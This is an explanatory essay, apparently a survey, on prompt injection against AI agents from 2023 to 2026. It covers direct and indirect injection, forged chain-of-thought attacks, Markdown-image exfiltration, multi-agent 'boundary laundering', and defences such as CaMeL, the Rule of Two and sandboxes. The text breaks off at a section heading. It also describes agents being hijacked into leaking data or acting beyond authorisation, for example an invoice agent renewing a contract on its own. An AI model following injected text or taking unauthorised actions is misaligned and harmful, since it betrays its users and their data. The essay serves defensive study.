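# Has the security of AI applications improved since 2023? Prompt injection, agent exploitation and the evidence on defences

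## How prompt injection works and what would count as progress

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Programmers named the problem in 2022, when the typical outcome was an embarrassing reply. Since then, companies have connected their assistants to web search, mailboxes and code, and many now sell agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as browse the web, run code, read files or send messages. An agent that follows an attacker's text can delete a file or send its user's private data to the attacker, a kind of theft called exfiltration.

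AI companies report large gains against prompt injection, while security researchers keep finding new cases of it. Both can be right, because "more secure" can mean several things, and applications can improve in one sense without improving in the others.

### One text with several authors

An assistant inside a mail program works from three pieces of text: the developer's standing instructions, such as to be brief; the user's request; and whatever the application fetches to meet that request, such as the latest email. The application joins them into one text, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it, and repeats. When the model calls a tool, the application adds the result to the end of the sequence and the model continues from there. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software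 developer Simon Willison (2025) describes the pieces as "glued together" and says that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers usually use short tags to divide the sequence of text a model reads into roles such as system, user and tool. The developer's system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should use text under a tool tag, such as a web page or an email, as information without following any instructions in it. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and the model has to learn in training how to treat them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed training models to follow this ranking. It compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, whoever wrote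 it.

Such training can make a model less likely to obey the wrong author, but it doesn't prevent the model from doing so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style outweighs the tag marking the source, so models represent a web page sentence that sounds like a user's request largely as if it were one. Developers also can't simply have the model ignore every command outside the user's own message, because people want assistants that can follow the steps in a setup guide when asked.

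### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation when the sentence to translate contained an instruction to write something else. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named this prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. He took it seriously because companies were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a visitor typed. On 16 September, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

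In Goodside's example the attacker types into the application, which makes it a direct injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker instead writes instructions into a web page, email or document that the assistant reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to get harmful content, while in a prompt injection a bad actor turns the system away from what its user wants.

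Not everyone keeps to this usage. Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people confuse the two terms. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues, the 2025 risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and MITRE's ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. The difference matters when reading test results, because a model that passes a jailbreak test by refusing to explain how to make a poison may still follow an injected instruction to forward somebody's mailbox.

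Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a small memory, and fed it prepared content. In one demonstration, the assistant read an incoming email and forwarded its hidden instructions to the user's contacts, so the email spread like a computer worm. In another, the assistant stored part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the attacker regained control when the user asked the assistant to recall their last conversation.

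The same team tested Microsoft's Bing Chat through a browser sidebar that could read the open page. Hidden text on the page led the assistant to coax the user into giving his real name and then offer a link that would leak it. Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them were not blocked when they came from a page. Injections against GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, worked in small examples but much less well in larger applications.

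Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. They said interactive conversations were hard to score and left measurement to later work, but reported that their attacks often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. They also kept their injections off the public web. Their study shows that the attack was possible in early 2023, and apparently easy, but they gave no percentage to compare with figures from 2026.

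### An email in four steps

Suppose a user asks her AI assistant to summarise an email from a caterer. As a prank, the caterer has used white type in the email to ask any AI assistant for the title of the user's next calendar entry.

The attack begins when the assistant opens the email and the hostile white line enters the model's input sequence along with the menu and the prices. The model then treats the line as part of its task, and the assistant looks up the calendar and sends a reply to the caterer. That reply is the exfiltration channel, the route by which the data leaves. A link or a request for an image can also serve as the channel. The last step is the harm, which depends on what the data reveals. A calendar entry that reads "dentist" would do hardly any harm, but if the caterer had asked for a password-reset message, he could take over an account.

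A defence can act at each of these points. At entry, a filter can look for suspicious text before the model sees it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of relying on this, because the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary deceptive messages, and detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie without the context. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which posed as a follow-up on a staff restructuring and asked for employee data to be sent to an outside service. The attack worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests that used one particular user request.

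At the compliance step, developers can train the model to disregard such text, or label the text more clearly as data. At the action step, they can use a deterministic control, a restriction that ordinary program code enforces regardless of the model's judgement. An allow-list, for instance, names the addresses, commands or tools that a system may use and blocks everything else. The assistant could also show the user the outgoing message and wait for her approval. Finally, the harm depends on what the assistant can access. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer assumes that some customers will fool him, and a computer limits how much he can refund.

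A prompt injection attack succeeds in e × c × a of all tasks, where e is the share of tasks in which hostile text reaches the model, c is the probability that the model then complies, and a is the probability that the resulting action then goes through. Training the model affects only c. A strict limit on outgoing messages lowers a, even if the model complies with every injected instruction.

### The lethal trifecta

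Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting systems that an attacker could use to steal data. These systems have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate outward. Each capability is an ordinary selling point, but together they let an attacker plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the system send out private data. The theft fails if the system lacks any of the three.

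An email assistant has all of them, since it can read private emails, receives text from anyone and can send messages. Willison also cites an official connector between agents and GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could publish proposed changes where an outsider could see them. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected by June 2025, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He worried about users who combine tools from different suppliers, because no single vendor then controls all the routes.

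The rule covers theft but not sabotage, since an agent that can delete files can do damage without an outward channel. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, told a security conference in June 2026 that researchers had already shown attacks with only two of the three properties present, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. He called the trifecta a helpful heuristic but warned against treating it as a complete defence.

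### Four senses of progress

In the simplest sense, progress means that models obey injected text less often. In June 2026, Willison described a public challenge in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running log of the subject. People sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training works, but added that it gives no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

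Progress can also mean that a successful injection does less damage. Claude's tool for fetching web pages rejects any address that the model has composed itself, so an injected instruction cannot get the model to write the user's secrets into an address and visit it. But in July 2026 Willison reported that the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, and that a researcher had used a chain of these links to spell out a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from accepting such links, a fix that did not require the model to get better at resisting injections.

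In a third sense, progress means turning safeguards on by default, since few users find and switch on optional ones. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, an automatic check approves or blocks each of the agent's actions in place of the user. Making it the default affects how many people have the check but not how well it works.

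The fourth sense is that fewer people are harmed, which is presumably what most users care about. Laboratory tests can't establish this because it requires counts of real victims, and even a falling count might mean only that criminals had moved to easier targets.

These four can move in different directions as agents gain tools. In an invented example, an assistant in 2023 encounters ten hostile texts a year and obeys one in five, so two attacks succeed. A later agent obeys only one in a hundred, but it reads the web all day and encounters a thousand, so ten succeed. Its user suffers five times as many successful attacks even though the success rate has fallen twentyfold. Each success may also do more harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel said that an injection used to produce a bad answer and can now set off a chain of actions. He added that controls designed for human operators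 can backfire, as in some attacks where an allow-list made the attacker's work easier because the commands he needed were already approved.

### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

Most of the numbers in this field are attack success rates, the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people compare these rates far too freely. A rate depends on which goals the testers chose, what they allowed the attacker to do, who judged success and how they counted it. Some studies count each try separately, while others count a goal as reached if any of several tries succeeds. They liken comparing these two kinds of rate to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

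An average success rate also doesn't show what the attacker achieved. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried five malicious tasks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, with the harmless email and the ransom weighted equally.

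Attackers can usually try again, so a small rate per attempt can be a large risk overall. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 messages still has a chance of about 63%. The formula also helps interpret the 6,000 failed emails. If the true success rate were one in 2,000, all 6,000 would still fail about one time in twenty, and someone who emailed 10,000 such assistants could expect five successes.

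Real attempts are seldom independent. The exact chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where each p is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Those chances fall when some targets are harder than others, because a run of failures suggests a hard target. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts per target the attacker has broken only about 43% of them, instead of the 63% expected if every target had a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt. NIST's figures show the same effect, with average success rising from 57% to 80% after 25 tries at each of the five tasks. Independent tries at 57% would have raised it to practically 100%.

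Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar in a jailbreak test with 100 harmful requests. When they changed the setting that controls how random a model's output is, the average success rate for a single try barely changed except at the highest values, but the distribution of success rates across individual requests changed a great deal. Two systems with the same average for a single try can therefore have different success rates when the attacker has a hundred tries. The simple formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure improves his chances with each try.

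That kind of learning separates the two main ways of testing a defence. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without seeing the defence. In an adaptive test, attackers watch how the defence behaves and revise their attempts. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether a new version has become more vulnerable to old attacks, but a developer can pass one by preparing only for the listed attacks. In NIST's experiment, the strongest attack from the existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report the same pattern for most of the 12 published defences they attacked. Adaptive results depend on the attackers' skill, time and money, so a low success rate may mean only that they gave up too early.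 NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one way to address this, which is to recruit many attackers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

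## Theory: why models confuse instructions with data, and designs that do not rely on the model

### The cure for SQL injection and why it does not carry over

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search the catalogue by title. If a careless programmer has the site paste the visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, the language of most databases, the database parses the whole string as one command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the command, and perhaps copy or delete the entire catalogue. A parameterised query prevents this. The site sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The text can't change that structure, whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise it as an attack.

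David C argues in his statement of December 2025 that the comparison with SQL injection misleads engineers into expecting the same kind of fix for prompt injection. Fixes for SQL injection enforce a distinction between instructions and data that databases make and language models do not. Role tags, and any sentence declaring a web page to be data, are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, so no part of the input works like the placeholder in a parameterised query.

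He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He prefers to compare prompt injection with the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using authority that the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model has. He recommends a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, for example, an assistant would have only the tools its owner would give that stranger.

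OpenAI has published much the same view of its own products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a security update for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The company's automated attacker had found that an email in the user's inbox could make the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The company says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI sells agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate their weakness, though it may well want customers to expect some failures.

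The single-channel argument rules out a guarantee that a model will resist injection, but it doesn't establish how often injections succeed. A model with no enforced boundary might obey one injected instruction in ten or one in ten million, and the argument would hold either way. It also leaves open whether training can make the rate very low. Answering that requires looking at how models tell instructions from data.

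### Style against labels

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist a command hidden in a web page. The model might identify the text as coming from a web page and give it no authority, however the attacker phrased it. Or it might have learned from examples that certain requests, such as uploading a file of passwords, are usually attacks. The second would fail against attacks that look unfamiliar.

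To separate the two, the researchers devised an attack that should work only if the model misidentifies the source of a text. Many current models write working notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and are meant to rely on them. The attacker adds a forged version of these notes to a request, including an argument that the request is permissible. The researchers tried the attack on six OpenAI models, using 313 harmful requests from a standard jailbreak test. The bare requests and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. With the forged notes, the success rate exceeded 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and ranged from 17% to 52% on three versions of GPT-5.

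Another language model then rewrote each forgery, keeping its argument but removing the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target's own notes. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. The change in style seems to be the cause. Rewriting may also have made the forgeries less persuasive, but persuasiveness seems to matter little here, because forgeries with absurd arguments, such as one that appealed to the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

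Researchers found that style outweighs the tag by studying the internal activity of four openly available models. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from that activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the tags' effects on the activity. When they put text written in the style of a user's message under a tool tag, the classifier gave the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role no more than 20%.

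The fall from 61% to 10% applies to forged notes in jailbreak requests, not to ordinary injection through web pages. It doesn't provide a defence either, because the attacker chooses the style. To test injection through web pages, the researchers wrapped a fixed command to send out a private file in 212 different framings, some of which simply declared that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. Success rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. This is weaker evidence of cause because the framings may differ in other ways that matter, although the relationship also held among framings that declared the same role.

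In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on whether defences have improved, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one. With forged notes added, the same command succeeded 56–70% of the time. A developer who had tested only the plain command would have thought most of these agents nearly immune.

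These findings don't prove that future models must fail in the same way. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and left larger models to later work. Style outweighs the tag in these models because of how their developers built and trained them, and no one has proved that a different design couldn't make the tag outweigh style. The team lists cleaner separation as an open question, but gives a reason to think that teaching models ever more attack patterns is a poor substitute. A model that learns to distrust anything resembling its own notes must also distrust its real notes, and a model that treats every upload as suspect will refuse uploads that its user wants.

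### People can be deceived too

In March 2026, OpenAI compared an assistant to a customer-service worker, which suggests answering the single-channel argument by limiting what a manipulated assistant can do. The company's engineers look for a source (a way for an attacker to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party). If the system blocks the path from source to sink, a successful attack on the model does less damage, and the model doesn't need a perfect internal boundary between instructions and data.

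This works well when the harmful act is separate from the agent's ordinary work. An agent that schedules meetings has no need to delete files, so its owner loses nothing by removing that ability. But many harmful acts look just like ordinary work. Sending attachments is part of an email assistant's job, and limiting them doesn't ensure that they go to the recipient the user had in mind. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, describes a similar case with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract.

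External limits on what a model can do help a great deal against theft and sabotage, but they do almost nothing to stop an attack that corrupts the model's judgement. For example, a recruiter's assistant can obey a hidden instruction in a CV to favour the candidate while using its tools only as permitted, so restricting its outgoing messages would not prevent the attack.

A trick that works on a model is also easier to reuse than one that works on a person. An attacker can open an account with the same assistant that his victims use, rehearse until a text works, and then send that text to all of them, whereas a fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next. This makes external limits more necessary for models than for staff. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist deception better than a human worker, but adds that using one won't always be feasible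 or affordable. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program that sits between the two models, carries out actions and stores the results.

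Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which issues a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The controller does this without showing the email to the privileged model, which then issues a command to summarise VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that VAR2 is ready. The privileged model then issues a command to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

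If the email contains a hidden command to delete all her mail, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no tool for deleting mail. The privileged model can delete mail, but it has seen only the names VAR1 and VAR2. Willison allows the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output in one case, when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then safely pass it on.

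Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also still use a corrupted summary to ask the user to copy scrambled private data into a website. And because the privileged model can't read emails, it can't change its plan in response to one about a rescheduled meeting.

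Two years later researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out a further flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps but must leave the quarantined model to read the notes. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will then carry out the original plan with that address and send the document to the attacker.

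### CaMeL: a plan, labels and a check

Debenedetti and colleagues also presented a remedy, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison described it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) as the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before either model reads any untrusted text. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system. A value computed from other values inherits their history. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that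 allows or denies the call after checking it and its labels.

The table shows how such a system handles Bob's document at each step. In this example, an attacker has planted in the notes an instruction to replace Bob's address with the attacker's, and only the user and Bob may read the document.

| Step of the plan | Result | What the interpreter records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The text of the notes | Source: a file that other people can edit |
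| Have the quarantined model extract the document's name | The correct name | Source: the notes, so untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | The attacker's address | Source: the notes, so untrusted |
| Fetch the document with that name | The document | Source: the user's drive; readers: the user and Bob |
| Send the document to the address | Blocked, or held for the user's approval | The address doesn't belong to a permitted reader |

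The document stays safe here even though the quarantined model has failed completely. CaMeL stops the attack by comparing a label with an address, and the attacker's wording can't change the result. In terms of the earlier formula, *e* × *c* × *a*, CaMeL keeps hostile text away from the planner and then lowers *a*, the chance that a harmful action goes through.

The guarantee has limits. If an attacker changes the document's name but not Bob's address, Bob may receive the wrong file, if he is allowed to read it. When a plan contains a choice, untrusted text can also determine which branch runs. The protection also depends on how well someone has written the policy. Debenedetti and colleagues say that prompt injection isn't fully solved, because users must write and maintain the policies, and because people who see too many approval requests start to accept them all. Willison, who has worked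 in application security for two decades, wrote that he struggles to think through such policies himself.

### What CaMeL costs

The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat applications where testers can plant attacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the attacks there in its own evaluation, while task performance remained "comparable".

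Later tests also found CaMeL secure, but measured much worse performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the full benchmark and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. The figure of 29 may be unfairly low, because the researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to their set-up and were promoting a competing system.

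*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) directly compares models' performance with and without CaMeL. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, is a co-author. Without any defence, the five models tested completed between 23% and 89% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, so results depend heavily on the model. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised ones, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, the losses were again smaller for those two than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that pattern holds, CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning.

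Some of the loss comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent reads a tool's output and adapts, while CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles the output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before the agents could do reasonably well.

Better planning won't recover every task, however. When a user asks an assistant to follow a setup guide or do whatever a colleague's email requests, the right actions depend on instructions in text that the planner mustn't read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 41 published defences of many kinds and found that 34 couldn't support such tasks. A 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", according to its abstract, quoted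 by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

CaMeL also takes more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models read about two thirds more text and wrote roughly 35 times as much. Part of the increase may be because the defended agents had up to five tries at each task. In *CapLite* (2026), a test of defences on small models, 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL. The paper's own system let none through and completed as many tasks at less than a fifth of the cost.

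The design is also harder to move to a new setting than its principle suggests. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that run shell commands and found no clear reduction in attack success. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. That limit is reasonable because shell commands are harder for a policy to check than many other actions. A call to send an email has a recipient that a policy can inspect, but a single shell command can read files, rewrite them and contact the internet.

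### When protected agents call one another

Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system isn't safe even if CaMeL protects every agent in it.

In the paper's demonstration, a coordinating agent had two helpers, one that could query a database and one that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the coordinator to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well. The database agent returned this text without its own planner or the coordinator's planner seeing it. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email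 to the attacker. The paper calls this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

They also prove that the problem is general. An agent has control-flow integrity if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A hierarchy of two or more agents lacks this integrity as a whole if any of them has a tool that returns untrusted text. If that agent has a subordinate, some user request will lead it to put the tool's output into an instruction to the subordinate. If it has only a superior, some request will lead the superior to call it twice and put its first answer into the second instruction. In both cases, an agent plans on the basis of untrusted text. The proof assumes only that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests, as they must be to be of much use.

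Their remedy gives agents separate channels for sending each other instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. Across five models on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the two channels. On AssetOpsBench, the extra channel reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

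GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL's help, but the paper warns that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to adaptive ones. The tests also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so they show what separating planning from reading can do by itself. A policy against emailing applicants' data to strangers might have stopped the theft in the paper's demonstration, even after the messaging agent had gone wrong.

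### Meta's Rule of Two

Most developers won't write an interpreter, but they can check an agent's design against Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy input, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

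The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it also covers sabotage. Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. Without [A], the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, so it cannot summarise a message from a new customer. Without [B], it has no access to real mail, so it is useful for little besides testing. Without [C], it can write only to trusted recipients or must show each draft to the user first, so she still has to do some of the tedious work she wanted to avoid.

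Some agents can avoid part of this drawback by changing properties partway through a session. An agent might, for example, browse the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. It could then no longer send those files out, even if a web page had instructed it to.

How much the rule protects depends on what a developer counts as trustworthy or sensitive. Meta gives close friends as an example of trusted senders, but the email worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 spread to the victim's contacts, so the next victim would have received it from someone they knew. Meta says that designs that follow the rule can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also concedes that the rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background with nobody there to approve their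 actions. An automatic check such as Claude's auto mode can replace the person, but security then depends on a model's judgement again.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment, where software outside the agent restricts which files it can open and which network addresses it can reach. The sandbox doesn't examine the agent's plan. If an injected instruction makes the agent try to upload a file to a server that isn't on the list of allowed addresses, the sandbox blocks the connection, even if the attacker fully controls the agent.

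OpenAI's guide for companies describes a programming agent assigned to fix a bug in private code. The code contains an instruction to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Repository rules should block both changes, limits on outgoing traffic should contain any attempt to contact the attacker, and the agent should be allowed to propose a fix but not to deploy it. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but a reviewer can catch such a change before it reaches customers. The guide uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after all such controls are in place.

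The same guide warns that a harness, the software connecting a model to its tools, doesn't by itself provide a sandbox. Two companies could therefore run the same agent with very different exposure to attack, and testing the model wouldn't reveal the difference.

Limits on outgoing traffic must cover requests from the user's device as well as the agent's own connections. In his 2023 proposal, Willison noted that an assistant can leak data just by displaying an image. The attacker gets the assistant to put private data into the image's address, and the user's device sends that address to the attacker's server when it loads the image. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks it. Willison recommended restricting both to an allow-list of sites that won't pass on what they receive, even through their access logs.

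These limits also restrict what an agent can do. A research assistant has to visit pages that nobody has listed in advance, and a programming agent often needs to download components. Each address that the owner allows makes the agent more useful but adds a possible route for data to leak. A legitimate site can also be such a route, as GitHub was in the case that Willison cited, so an allow-list that includes it wouldn't stop the theft. Even a sandbox with no outgoing connections can't stop an agent from damaging the files inside it.

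### What products use

Of these designs, the ones companies report using in their products mostly limit outgoing data or ask the user for approval. OpenAI's March 2026 post describes a ChatGPT safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the model find another way. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in the Deep Research tool. Applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that checks for unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts outside connections further, and Anthropic similarly limits which addresses Claude's page-fetching tool will open.

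These measures protect against part of what CaMeL is designed to stop. They act when data is about to leave, but the model that plans the work still reads the hostile page. The post doesn't mention using separate models for planning and reading. According to the post, safety training makes the model refuse in most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, and Safe Url is for the rest, so the first barrier in ChatGPT is still the model's own judgement.

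There is less evidence of the Rule of Two in products. Meta's examples are all hypothetical, so they don't show that its own assistants follow the rule. One of OpenAI's recommendations to Atlas users in December 2025 comes close to it. They can run the agent in a logged-out mode, where it browses the open web without access to their accounts and so lacks most of property [B]. But this leaves the decision to the user, and it removes the access the agent needs to be useful for mail, shopping or banking. OpenAI's guide of August 2026 recommends that companies use sandboxes and limit outgoing traffic, but that isn't evidence that they do.

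## Default safeguards in chat clients from 2023 to 2026

A chat client is the web, desktop or phone application through which a person uses an AI assistant. In early 2023, the clients of several leading assistants had a common weakness in that they would display an image, or offer a link, whose address the model had filled with the user's private data. Researchers reported this to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that year, and all four changed their products. The fixes are in ordinary software, so an outsider can repeat an old attack and see whether it still works. This allows an unusually clear before-and-after comparison of the routes by which data leaves, but it doesn't measure how readily the model follows an attacker's instructions.

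### How an image request carries data away

A web address can include a search term or a tracking code after the site's name. The browser sends the whole address to the site, which often logs the request.

Take a user who has told her assistant that she plans to leave her employer, and who then asks it to summarise a web page about pensions. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the page. The theft takes four steps:

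1. The model follows the instruction and adds an image to its summary. It writes the image in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and puts a short description of the conversation into the image's address.
2. The chat client converts the Markdown into a formatted reply that includes the image.
3. The user's browser requests the image from the attacker's server, as it would for an image on any page. The request contains the whole address, including the description of the conversation.
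4. The server logs the address and returns a transparent image one pixel wide. The user sees an ordinary summary.

Security researchers call this a zero-click leak because the user does nothing after asking the question. A link to the same address requires the user to click it. Agents that open pages themselves and services that preview links can also request the address without the user's browser.

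Reading the assistant's answers is a poor way to notice such leaks. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a test of automatic link previews on a locally run agent. The attack caused an unintended request about 89% of the time. Checks that looked only at the agent's written output missed 95% of the successful attacks.

In the image attack, the client, not the model, sends the request to the attacker. The client's developer can therefore block it without making the model more resistant to prompt injection.

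### Two discoveries in spring 2023

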